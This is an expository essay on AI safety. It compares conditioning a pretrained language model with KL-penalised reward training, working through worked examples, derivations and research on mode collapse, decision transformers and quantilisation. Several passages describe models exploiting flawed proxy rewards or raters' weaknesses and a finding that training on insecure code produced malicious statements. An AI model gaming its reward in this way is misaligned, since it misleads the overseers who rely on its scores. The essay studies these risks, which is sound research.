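# Conditioning a pretrained predictor versus optimising an agent as a safety strategy

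## Two ways to get useful work from a language model

A language model is a computer program, nowadays a very large neural network, that estimates how likely any piece of text is. Developers train it to predict text that people have written. The result, before any further training, is called a base model. It has learned a great deal but does little of what people ask. Given a question, it may well produce another question instead of an answer.

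Developers can get useful work from a base model in two broad ways. They can condition it, which means restricting or reweighting its predictions so that it predicts the kind of text they want. Or they can train it to score highly on some measure of success, much as one trains a program to win at chess. AI safety researchers have argued since about 2022 over whether conditioning is safer. Some also hold that training for a score is itself a form of conditioning if it includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The trained model would then still be a predictor of plausible text rather than the optimiser one might have feared, a system that selects its outputs for their effect on some score or outcome.

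### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any opening string, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in an existing document. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the right token would have had a slightly higher probability. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. If half the documents continue with one token and half with another, the best output is a probability of one half for each.

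Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text, given what comes before it, gives the probability of the whole text. If "Blot" has a probability of 0.3 after some question, and "it" has a probability of 0.5 after "Blot", then "Blot it" has a probability of 0.15. In this sense, a language model is a probability distribution over all possible texts. To generate text, a computer draws the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

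Predicting text well takes many other skills. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A system that cannot multiply will not reliably predict the rest. Similarly, to predict a story about two colleagues competing for the same job well, a system has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

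The network, though, learns to predict the written record, not the world behind it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the collection of training data to a camera, because web pages, scraping software and filters stand between the world and the text the model predicts. If people usually get something wrong, the accurate prediction is their wrong answer. A predictor in the paper's sense also gives its best available prediction at each point and never steers, which would mean choosing an output to make later tokens easier to predict. Next-token training gives no direct incentive to steer, because it scores the network against existing documents and does not feed the network's own output back to it.

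### Conditioning, with a wine stain

Suppose someone on a web forum asks "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and a base model divides nearly all its probability among four replies. The probabilities are invented.

| Reply | Base model | With a handbook title above the question | After filtering for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blot it and cover it with salt." | 15% | 60% | 75% |
| "Dab it with white vinegar." | 5% | 25% | 25% |
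| "Same here, did you ever find out?" | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| "Buy a red carpet." | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Without intervention, the model gives advice one time in five. The simplest way to get advice more often is to change the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If the title of a professional cleaner's handbook appears above the question, the model predicts what would follow in a document with that title. Developers built rudimentary chat assistants this way. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt by Askell and colleagues that consisted of fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, which made another helpful reply the likely continuation.

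Filtering changes neither the prompt nor the parameters. Suppose we draw a hundred replies and keep only those that give advice, which leaves about twenty. Among those twenty, salt still outnumbers vinegar by three to one. This method discards about eighty replies here, and would discard thousands or millions for a rarer kind of text.

Further training can make the effect of the filter permanent. Developers continue next-token training on the replies that passed until the model gives salt 75% and vinegar 25% without the filter. This determines how the model answers questions about wine on a carpet, but not how it will answer questions about curtains or anything else. If such training amounts to conditioning, each example is evidence about what sort of author is writing, and predictions on other subjects shift to match. Marks and colleagues interpret a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues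 this way. Language models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests began to express a wish to harm people. On this interpretation, the models changed because someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious.

Both methods condition on text. The handbook title makes the model predict a document with that title, which might be a parody. The filter keeps replies that look like advice, whether or not salt helps a carpet. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. In their example, one can condition on a camera in a vault showing a diamond, but not on a diamond being there.

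### Training for reward

Reinforcement learning needs no reference text. The model writes replies, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for chat assistants, people rate sample replies, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the score. Such a score is a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designers want but sometimes fails to match it.

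A fifth reply, "Pour bleach on it, works every time", appears once in a thousand attempts from the base model. Following this advice would ruin carpets, but raters who never see the carpet may give the reply the highest score because it sounds confident. Training that optimised only the score would, if it succeeded completely, move all the probability to the highest-scoring reply, however rare that reply was before.

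Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text the trained model writes, they take the natural logarithm of how many times as likely it is under the trained model as under the base model, then average the results. The unit is the nat, and two identical models are 0 nats apart. Filtering made both pieces of advice five times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so filtering moved the model by 1.6 nats. A model that always recommends salt is 1.9 nats from the base model, and one that always recommends bleach is 6.9 nats from it.

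If salt and vinegar earn the same reward and everything else earns none, a model that always recommends salt scores as well as one that mixes salt and vinegar in the old proportion. But the mixture incurs the smallest penalty of any model that always recommends one of the two. So if the penalty is small but not zero, the best result that reward training can reach is almost exactly the distribution that filtering gave. The idea that the two methods are equivalent comes from this result, which a short Bayesian derivation extends to graded rewards.

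The penalty for recommending bleach may be too small to prevent it. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so a reply that was a thousand times less likely than another is penalised by just 6.9 nats more. Developers choose how many points of reward to subtract per nat, a coefficient written as β. If β is 0.1, always recommending bleach loses about 0.7 points, and a mistaken reward model could easily overrate bleach by more than that.

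### Selected for a score, or searching for one

Pre-training and reward training are both optimisation. Gradient descent searches for parameters that predict well in the first case and earn reward in the second, but the finished network does not necessarily search for anything when it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that do well by an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap holds water in well because people searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does not search. The paper also offers evolution as a loose analogy. Selection for reproductive success produced plants, which rely on inherited routines, and people, who make plans, often for goals other than having children.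 An agent, in the sense relevant to this dispute, is an optimiser that acts over several steps and takes its own later actions into account.

On this account, whether a model is an optimiser depends on its internal workings and can't be determined from behaviour alone. Each side of the dispute therefore risks making a mistake. One is to conclude that a model pursues reward because reward shaped it. The other is to conclude that a model is internally a predictor because its outputs have the distribution of a conditioned predictor, even though quite different computations can produce the same outputs.

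The difference shows once circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze-running program that is rewarded for reaching doors. Every door in training is red, so a program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same score. Their scores can differ once the doors are blue and other objects in the maze are red.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a system with reward does not imply that it will seek reward. On this account, reward is a signal that strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the routines that spot rubbish and grab it, but need not make the robot care about reward itself. Selecting for reward equally selects for whatever reliably goes along with it.

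This seems logically right, but it gives limited reassurance. A system that understands its situation well might score higher by aiming at reward directly than by aiming at a clean floor, and training would then favour the reward-seeker. Pretraining also exposes language models to text about rewards before any reward training begins, and Turner's essay does not analyse the case of a pretrained model. Even without seeking reward, a robot that searches for the plan that leaves the floor cleanest is still an optimiser.

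### The hope and its three parts

Proponents of conditioning hope that a predictor of human text will stay within what people plausibly write. That includes error and malice, but people have long experience of both. If a harmful output scores well, however, optimising an agent will tend to find it, whether or not any person would have written it.

A predictor can produce a villain's words, but the usual reply to this concern is that it does not share the villain's aims. Marks and colleagues trace this idea to several earlier writers, beginning in 2022 with Andreas and the pseudonymous author janus, who called such a model a "simulator". The laws of physics govern both nurses and poisoners without having the aims of either, and a simulator is supposed to relate to the characters in its text in the same way. In the current version by Marks and colleagues, pre-training produces many possible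 characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, provided that the model predicts humans and not other AI systems. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) thinks RLHF is probably no more dangerous than conditioning at a given level of usefulness. He suspects that the differences are small and that experiments are needed to settle the question.

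The claim that reward training with a KL penalty is safe because it is conditioning has three parts:

1. Equal distribution: the trained model gives texts the same probabilities as the base model would under some condition.
2. Predictor inside: the trained model still works internally by predicting text, and does not search for outputs that score well.
3. Safe prediction: the text that it predicts under that condition is harmless to produce and to use.

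Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. The wine-stain arithmetic supports equal distribution but doesn't show what computation produces the percentages. And a model that really is a predictor, correctly conditioned, may still predict the words of someone who confidently and wrongly recommends bleach. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between the "inner" problem of getting a model that really is a predictor and the "outer" problem of choosing what it should predict.

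There is already some evidence that deployed assistants are not strictly conditioned predictors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a text in which a coin flip decides whether the user asks for a harmless probability exercise or for help with poisoning a city's water. Continuing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, the model assigned 88% probability to the outcome that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other, whereas across many variants its base model typically split the odds about evenly. Marks and colleagues judge the view that later training simply is conditioning "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence", though this bias falls far short of showing that the model is an agent with plans.

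Seven cases bear on equal distribution, predictor inside and safe prediction. Rewarding a model for saying "Paris" tests equal distribution in a case small enough to work out by hand. A three-card game bears on predictor inside, because repeated conditioning in the game ends in optimal play. A teacher model trained to please its student tests safe prediction by showing whether closeness to a predictor prevents harm. The thought experiment of asking for a finished solution to the alignment problem assumes the first two parts and tests only safe prediction. Chat assistants trained on human ratings test predictor inside, which for them is called the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Reasoning models trained on tasks with checkable answers test whether equal distribution still holds when the reward comes from correct answers. Scientist AI, a research programme for a predictor meant to have no goals,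 tests whether designers can secure predictor inside on purpose.

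## Rewarding a model for saying “Paris”

In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues trained a language model with a reward of one point for any text containing the word "Paris" and zero otherwise. Repeating the word earned nothing extra, but the model still ended up writing it as often as it could. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat such failures as the normal result of maximising reward. They also show that a KL penalty turns the problem into one of updating the base model on evidence. The claim of equal distribution depends on this result.

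The repetition seems pointless under that reward, but it probably happens because a language model draws each token at random. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.3 at each of ten positions, about 3% of its texts still miss the word. At 0.5, about 0.1% do. Training therefore keeps raising the probability, and nothing in the reward favours ordinary prose.

### Why reward alone ends in a single text

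In this invented example, a base model can produce only three texts, and the reward is the number of times a text mentions "Paris". "The train was late again" has a base probability of 0.899 and a reward of 0. "We changed trains in Paris" has a base probability of 0.100 and a reward of 1. "Paris Paris Paris Paris Paris" has a base probability of 0.001 and a reward of 5.

The base model's average reward is 0.105. Each percentage point of probability moved from the text about the late train to the text that repeats "Paris" five times raises that average by 0.05, so the best model under this reward always writes "Paris" five times. As in the example of bleach on the carpet, this is true however rare the highest-reward text was under the base model.

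Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, if one text scored highest, the optimal model would still produce only that text.

With Khalifa's original reward, the two Paris texts earn the same reward, so the optimum is no longer unique. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every mixture of acceptable texts then earns exactly 1. The reward doesn't favour a normal sentence about Paris over a string of repetitions, so which one the model produces depends on incidental details of training.

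### The optimum with a KL penalty

Write base(x) for the probability that the base model gives to a text x, r(x) for the reward of that text, and q(x) for its probability under the model in training. With the penalty, developers maximise

score(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / base(x) )

where Σ means a sum over all texts. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the base model. Both sums weight each text by q(x), so they merge into one:

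score(q) = −β · Σ q(x) · ( ln q(x) − ln base(x) − r(x)/β )

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the bracket is the logarithm of a single fraction:

score(q) = −β · Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / ( base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) )

The product base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is nearly a probability distribution, except that over all texts it adds up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives the target distribution:

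target(x) = base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Now replace the product with Z · target(x). The logarithm of Z is the same for every text and comes out of the sum:

score(q) = β · ln Z − β · KL(q, target)

Training cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The target distribution is therefore the only optimum, and any change that improves the score brings the trained model closer to it. The proof needs only a positive β and a reward with an upper limit.

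Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for this kind of training. Reward training with no target distribution degenerates, while other methods that minimise divergence from a target give comparable results without reinforcement learning. They infer that the success comes from matching a distribution rather than maximising reward.

### The base model as a prior

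Bayes' rule updates beliefs on evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The target distribution has the same form, with base(x) as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood.

The match is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a likelihood and β is 1. Suppose a base model answers a question bluntly with probability 0.8 and politely with probability 0.2. A quarter of readers find the blunt reply inoffensive, and all of them find the polite one inoffensive. The reward for each reply is the logarithm of the fraction of readers who find it inoffensive. Multiplying each reply's original probability by that fraction gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for the blunt reply and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the polite one, so the trained model at its optimum gives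 each reply half the time. Conditioning the base model on a random reader finding the reply inoffensive gives the same probabilities.

Most rewards are not logarithms of probabilities. A reward of 5, for example, cannot be, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. But adding the same amount to every reward leaves the target unchanged, since dividing by Z cancels it. We can therefore subtract the highest reward from all of them, so that exp(r(x)/β) always lies between 0 and 1. We can then sample from the target without training by drawing a text x from the base model, keeping it with probability exp(r(x)/β), and otherwise discarding it and drawing again.

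However, the evidence in this recipe is only that the text survived a random selection weighted by reward, which may not match anything that could be put in a prompt, such as "a careful author wrote this". Conversely, almost any distribution over texts that the base model could produce is the target of some reward. Even the model that always writes "Paris" five times is the base model conditioned on the text being "Paris" five times. The claim that the trained model equals the base model under some condition is therefore general but very weak. It becomes informative once we know the condition and how improbable the base model found it.

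### What β does

For the three texts and β = 1, the products are 0.899 × 1, 0.100 × 2.72 and 0.001 × 148.4. They add up to 1.319, and dividing each by this total gives the third row of the table below. The other rows come from the same calculation.

| | Late train (reward 0) | One "Paris" (reward 1) | Five "Paris" (reward 5) | Average reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 nats |
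| β = 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.003 nats |
| β = 1 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.5 nats |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 4.7 | 6.2 nats |
| β = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 5.0 | 6.9 nats |

The same formula can produce a barely noticeable update or something very close to pure maximisation, so knowing that training used a KL penalty is little help in predicting how a model will behave unless one also knows β and the scale of the rewards. In Bayesian terms, halving β squares every likelihood, as if two independent sources had supplied the same evidence. At β = 0.5, the probability of the blunt reply falls from a half to a fifth, as it should if two random readers had both found the reply inoffensive. At β = 0.001, the reward counts as much as the judgments of a thousand independent readers, which is a strange way to treat a single reward model because its mistakes will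 be the same every time.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare texts in pairs, which removes Z from the calculation. The log-odds between two texts under the target equal their log-odds under the base model plus their difference in reward divided by β. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that value, if two texts are equally likely under the base model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward text more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the target.

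The same formula gives the value of β at which a rare text becomes more likely than a common one. In the table this happens at β = 0.735, where the reward advantage of 5, divided by β, equals the logarithm of 899. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was rarer under the reference model. The formula predicted a switch at about β = 0.132, and the preferred answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

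The same β also affects different base models differently. Dymetman calculates the effect for rewards of 0 or 1. If a tenth of the base model's outputs pass the test, a β of about 0.23 gives a target in which 90% pass. If half of them pass, a β of 0.45 is enough. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the share they want and calculate β from it, which seems sensible.

### The price of a condition

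In the wine-stain example, filtering made each surviving reply five times as likely and cost ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Conditioning on any event E, for example that the text contains "Paris", works the same way. If base(E) is the share of base-model texts that fall in E, every surviving text becomes 1/base(E) times as likely as before, and the cost is the logarithm of that factor:

KL = ln( 1/base(E) ) = −ln base(E)

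Conditioning the base model on something true of half of all texts produces a model 0.7 nats away from it. The distance is 6.9 nats for a condition that 1 in 1,000 texts satisfies, and 13.8 nats for one that 1 in a million satisfies. Any other model that always satisfies the condition is further from the base model.

If a trained model lies 6.9 nats from its base model, training has moved it as far as a 1-in-1,000 condition would. The model need not match such a condition in any natural sense. A model that always recommends bleach is that far from its base model, and so is one that chooses freely among a thousand replies with a combined base probability of 0.001.

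The yardstick also sets a limit on rare outputs, though a loose one. Suppose E has a share A under the base model and a share μ under the trained one. Dymetman's formula for the smallest possible divergence is

μ · ln( μ/A ) + (1 − μ) · ln( (1 − μ)/(1 − A) )

By this formula, raising an output's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 50% takes only 2.8 nats, and one nat is enough to raise it to 22%. Developers who want to keep a harmful output rare therefore need a very small allowance, or a base model that almost never produces it.

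Averaging over prompts loosens the limit further. A model can behave exactly like its base model on 99 prompts out of 100, always give a reply with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 on the hundredth, and still have an average divergence of only 0.07 nats. An evaluator who saw only the average would think that training had hardly changed the model.

### Filtering and best-of-n

As in the salt and vinegar example, KL-penalised training on a reward of 0 or 1 approaches filtering as β shrinks towards zero. Under Khalifa's reward, the limit is a model that writes the sentence about changing trains 99% of the time and the repetition 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base model. In theory, the penalty therefore prevents the failure in the Paris example. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes aiming for this filtered distribution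 directly, because it is the closest to the base model of all distributions that always pass the test.

Reward training avoids the filter's cost in discarded texts. It spends its effort in advance, and the finished model then needs only one draw.

Best-of-n is a common alternative that, like filtering, needs no training. It draws n texts from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = 10 and the three texts above, it keeps the late train 34% of the time, the ordinary Paris sentence 65% and the repetition 1%. No value of β gives these proportions. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the texts, so a reward of 5,000 points for the repetition would give the same result. It can make a text at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, because each of the n draws comes from that model.

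If ties are rare, best-of-n diverges from the base model by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The divergence is smaller when many texts tie, as in the example, where it is 0.9 nats for n = 10. That is nearly twice the divergence of the β = 1 model in the table, yet the average reward is slightly lower (0.7, against 0.8 for the β = 1 model).

KL-penalised training always achieves the highest average reward for its divergence, because that is what it optimises. Here it does so by giving 11% probability to an answer that repeats "Paris" five times. This is efficient if the answer's reward of 5 is correct, but if that reward is an error, best-of-10 is much safer because it raises the answer's probability to only 1%.

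### Whether a spread of texts is worth having

Korbak and colleagues treat it as a failure when a model collapses to producing one text, even if that text is the best one. Alignment researchers who discussed the paper with Korbak on a forum disagreed about this.

One position was that the best action is not random, so a model should usually pick whatever looks best given what it knows. One commenter gave the example of a maze, where someone who wants the shortest route has no use for a range of nearly shortest ones. Developers who want ten different answers can reward difference, for example by asking for a solution that works given that all the earlier attempts failed. On this view, closeness to web text is a shortcut, but the KL penalty is still useful because it keeps the model exploring during training and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

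The opposing position started from doubts about the reward. If nobody can ever score "tell the truth" reliably, then staying close to human text is one of the few protections against training on bad scores. A good Bayesian would not discard the prior because of a fallible reward model's scores. And if the system's purpose is to predict the world, the penalty is justified in principle, because it lets us interpret the feedback as extracting one conditional distribution from the predictor.

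Much of this depends on whether the system is meant to make decisions or to model what people would write, as the participants said. But the dispute also conflates randomness with the weight given to the base model. Any protection comes from that weight, and randomness adds little to it. A developer could calculate r(x) + β · ln base(x) for every text and always output the one with the highest total. The output would not be random, but the base model would count for as much as it does in the target distribution. At β = 1 this rule chooses the late train, whose total of −0.1 beats −1.3 for the ordinary Paris sentence and −1.9 for the repetition. The β = 0.5 model, by contrast, is random but writes the repetition 93% of the time.

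Randomness has other uses. Korbak and colleagues mention that a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain a model is, and that the single most likely text is often poor. The second point also counts against the rule just described.

### When training misses the target

The theorem describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from training the model to reach it, and either step can fail on its own. Models often collapse to a few outputs even with a KL penalty, and researchers disagree about which step causes this.

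GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the target distribution. When rewards differ and β is small, the target puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring text. When rewards are equal, it preserves the base model's imbalance, so a correct but unusual answer stays unusual. In their view, a collapsed model is often the correct solution to its training problem. They keep this diagnosis in the 2026 conference version of their paper and argue that it applies whichever training algorithm developers use.

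One of their own experiments only partly fits the diagnosis. They rewarded a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 1 point for answering either "1" or "2" in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model had favoured. But because both answers earned the same reward, the target keeps the base model's odds between them. Some of the collapse must therefore come from training, since runs that give only "2" reverse the base model's preference, and runs that give only "1" exaggerate it unless the odds were already extreme.

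Dymetman shows how that can happen, with an example small enough to compute exactly. The texts are strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string earns a reward of 1 if its last symbol matches its first. Nine of the 27 strings qualify, and the filtered base model spreads its probability over all nine. The model in training generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it generates the last. It can still earn the reward by repeating one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2 it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to 000 alone. Yet the six qualifying strings with a different middle symbol make up about half of the filtered distribution.

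So a penalty meant to preserve the base model's variety produced a model with almost none, because the model could not represent the target and lowering β made failing the test count more and more against it. Large language models can look much further back than one symbol. But according to Dymetman, researchers suspect that even a condition as simple as the presence of a particular word, the kind Khalifa rewarded, produces a distribution that no ordinary language model can match exactly.

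Kruszewski and colleagues and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attribute the loss of variety to an asymmetry in the reverse KL divergence, KL(q, target), which training minimises. It penalises a model severely for writing texts that the target excludes but only mildly for neglecting some that the target includes. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this asymmetry matters only if the model cannot match the target, because the divergence is zero in both directions when it does. In Dymetman's example the model cannot match the target, so the two explanations are compatible. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising average reward, and the KL penalty only opposes it.

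Conditioning can also reduce variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model's outputs become less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, even if it keeps its full range of right ones. An exact filter has this effect. Telling whether training has conditioned a model or collapsed it therefore requires comparing the relative odds of the acceptable outputs before and after training.

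Remedies for collapse can also move a model away from conditioning. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of unusual good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In their experiments with language models, this mostly improved variety without reducing quality. Applied to Khalifa's reward, though, it would make "Paris Paris Paris Paris Paris" as likely as "We changed trains in Paris", since both pass the test. The base model gives the second sentence a hundred times the probability of the first, and advocates of conditioning hope to keep that difference.

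### One distribution, several possible programs

The proof does not depend on how the model computes q(x), so it would hold for a neural network or a printed table of probabilities. The sampling recipe above, which draws texts and keeps each with a probability that depends on its reward, produces exactly the target distribution. A program that followed it would contain the reward function and choose among candidate texts by their score, which comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an optimiser. But a predictor that had only changed its estimate of what kind of document it was continuing could produce the same texts at the same rates.

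Generating text one token at a time makes a conditioned predictor and an optimised agent even harder to tell apart. Suppose half of a base model's texts open with "My holiday" and half with "My dentist", and that "Paris" appears later in 10% of the holiday texts and 1% of the dentist texts. Conditioned on containing "Paris", the model opens with "My holiday" ten times in eleven. To get this right, the network has to represent how likely "Paris" is to follow each opening before it generates one. This can be described as inferring the subject of the text or as steering towards a place where "Paris" will fit. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, so the theorem supports the claim that the output distributions are equal but doesn't settle whether the network still contains a predictor.

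### When the world writes part of the text

So far the model has written every token itself. When it searches the web or talks to a person, other parties write some of the tokens, and the equivalence with conditioning can fail.

Suppose a model can write "keep" and earn 1 point, or write "bet", after which a random number generator awards 5 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The base model chooses each half the time, and β is 1. Conditioning applies to whole transcripts, including the generator's output. A transcript with a winning bet gets a weight of exp(5), about 148, so 85% of transcripts in the conditioned distribution contain a bet. Most of these bets win, because conditioning raises the probability of winning a bet as well as the probability of making one.

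In a real deployment, the condition does not affect the generator. A model that chose "bet" 85% of the time, as in the conditioned distribution, would still win only one bet in ten. Under KL-penalised training with the real generator, the optimal policy is to bet 38% of the time, because the model controls only its own word and the average reward of betting is 0.5. Without the penalty, the best policy is never to bet.

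In this setting the conditioned predictor takes the most risks of the three, because it conditions correctly and gambles are common among transcripts that ended well. Reward training avoids this error by treating the generator as something it cannot change, as one would expect an agent to do. The equivalence holds where the rest of the world responds predictably to what the model writes. Elsewhere, developers have to choose between a model that matches the conditional and one that performs well, at least if they condition only once.

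## A three-card game, and how repeated conditioning produces an optimal player

Suppose a model has learned to predict people who play a simple card game at random. Conditioned on winning, it wins two games out of three. If developers repeatedly retrain it on its own wins, it wins nine games out of ten after four rounds and approaches perfect play after that. Each round is ordinary next-token training on selected games. Repeated conditioning alone can therefore produce the behaviour expected of an optimiser.

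### Asking a predictor for a high score

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict players' moves, then used those models to play. They took records of video games and simulated robot tasks, and before each move they inserted the number of points the player earned from that move on. A transformer, the kind of neural network most language models use, learned to predict each move from what came before it, including that number. To make the model play, one enters a desired score, and the model predicts the move of a player who is about to earn that much. After each move, a program subtracts the points just earned from the desired score, and the model predicts the next move.

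The model can play much better than whoever produced the records. In one test, a player has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door in another. Random play succeeds 3% of the time. A decision transformer trained on 10,000 random games and conditioned on success succeeded 95% of the time. A model that simply copied the successful games did equally well, so the gain came from selecting those games. The transformer also seems to matter little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a later version without a transformer matched the original on most of a standard set of simulated walking tasks, with far fewer parameters.

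For text, the score can be a rating. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of text that a classifier had checked for offensive content. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence, then generated text by starting the model with the "good" marker. Its output had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. The method also reduced leaks of personal information and breaches of a Python style guide. The output was somewhat less varied than the ordinary model's, but the variety did not collapse.

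Markers let the model learn from the bad text as well, whereas a filter removes it. Filtering out low-scoring documents reduced general ability more than adding markers did on two of the three tasks. Labelling the text from the start also helped. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013. Adding them for only the second half of training gave 0.0018, and for only the last tenth, 0.0023.

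These models were still vulnerable to hostile prompts. When Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that provoked bad output, the scores for bad output kept rising over ten rounds, with no clear sign of levelling off. The experiment also did not show that conditioning beats RLHF, because the team left reinforcement learning with a KL penalty out of the comparison after failing to get competitive results from it. In a follow-up, the 2023 report on Google's PaLM 2, Anil and colleagues obtained good results on offensive text by marking only a fraction of the training data.

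### A high but ordinary score

One alignment researcher argued on a forum that conditioning on ratings in this way is better than RLHF for language models. On this view, RLHF trains something like an agent that lives in a world of text and steers towards favoured texts, while conditioning trains a simulator of the many people who might have written a text with the given rating. RLHF therefore tends to remove any variation that affects the score, whereas a conditioned model still produces the range of texts that received the given rating, which is useful to someone who wants several suggestions to choose from.

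The other claimed benefit of conditioning is that one can ask for a high score that people regularly achieve. Suppose raters give 8 out of 10 to the advice to put salt or vinegar on a wine stain, and 10 to the confident advice to pour bleach on it. Reward training with a weak penalty produces a model that recommends bleach. A model conditioned on a rating of 8 never recommends bleach, and it recommends salt and vinegar in the same proportions as before conditioning. But if someone asks the same model for a 10, it recommends only bleach.

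This is a form of quantilisation. A quantiliser draws at random from the best 10%, say, of what some trusted source would produce, instead of picking the output with the highest score. No output can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under that source, so bleach rises from 1 reply in 1,000 to at most 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues tested the same idea by copying only the best-scoring tenth of recorded play. On robot tasks with plenty of data, this did about as well as a decision transformer. With little data it could do far worse. In the game Breakout it scored 29, against 268 for the decision transformer, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

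Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, also see an advantage in choosing the level of reward, because developers can then avoid asking for more ability than a model has. They add that the same control makes it easy to ask for far too much, and they consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly.

The forum argument included concessions. A model that has to predict text at every rating has a harder task than one that only has to score well, and it usually performs worse. Such a model still exploits raters' weaknesses, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme. Variety also matters less for a system that acts in the physical world than for one that writes.

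Commenters doubted the contrast. One wrote that reinforcement learning and imitation both produce a rule for choosing the next token, and that it is unclear why only reinforcement learning should produce agents. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned by imitating highly rated samples, yet it seemed to have lost as much variety as models trained with reinforcement learning. The researcher replied that imitating a model's own best outputs might amount to a step of reinforcement learning, and admitted never having seen anyone check a decision transformer for the same loss of variety. The commenter saw no particular reason to believe this explanation, but there is now a proof of something very close to it for cases where the outcome is a win or a loss.

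### Lucky winners and unseen scores

Like the conditioned predictor that bet too often, a decision transformer learns from players who were merely lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three choices that appear equally often in the records. One always gives 1 point. Another gives 1 point half of the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. A third of the records that ended with exactly 1 point therefore come from this gamble. A model conditioned on scoring 1 point takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17 points, however much data it learns from.

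Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group does not help predict the game's random events. It then labels each record with its group's average score. Asking for 1 point now means asking for play that earns 1 point on average. This raised the score from about 0 to the maximum of 1 in the gambling game, and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent.

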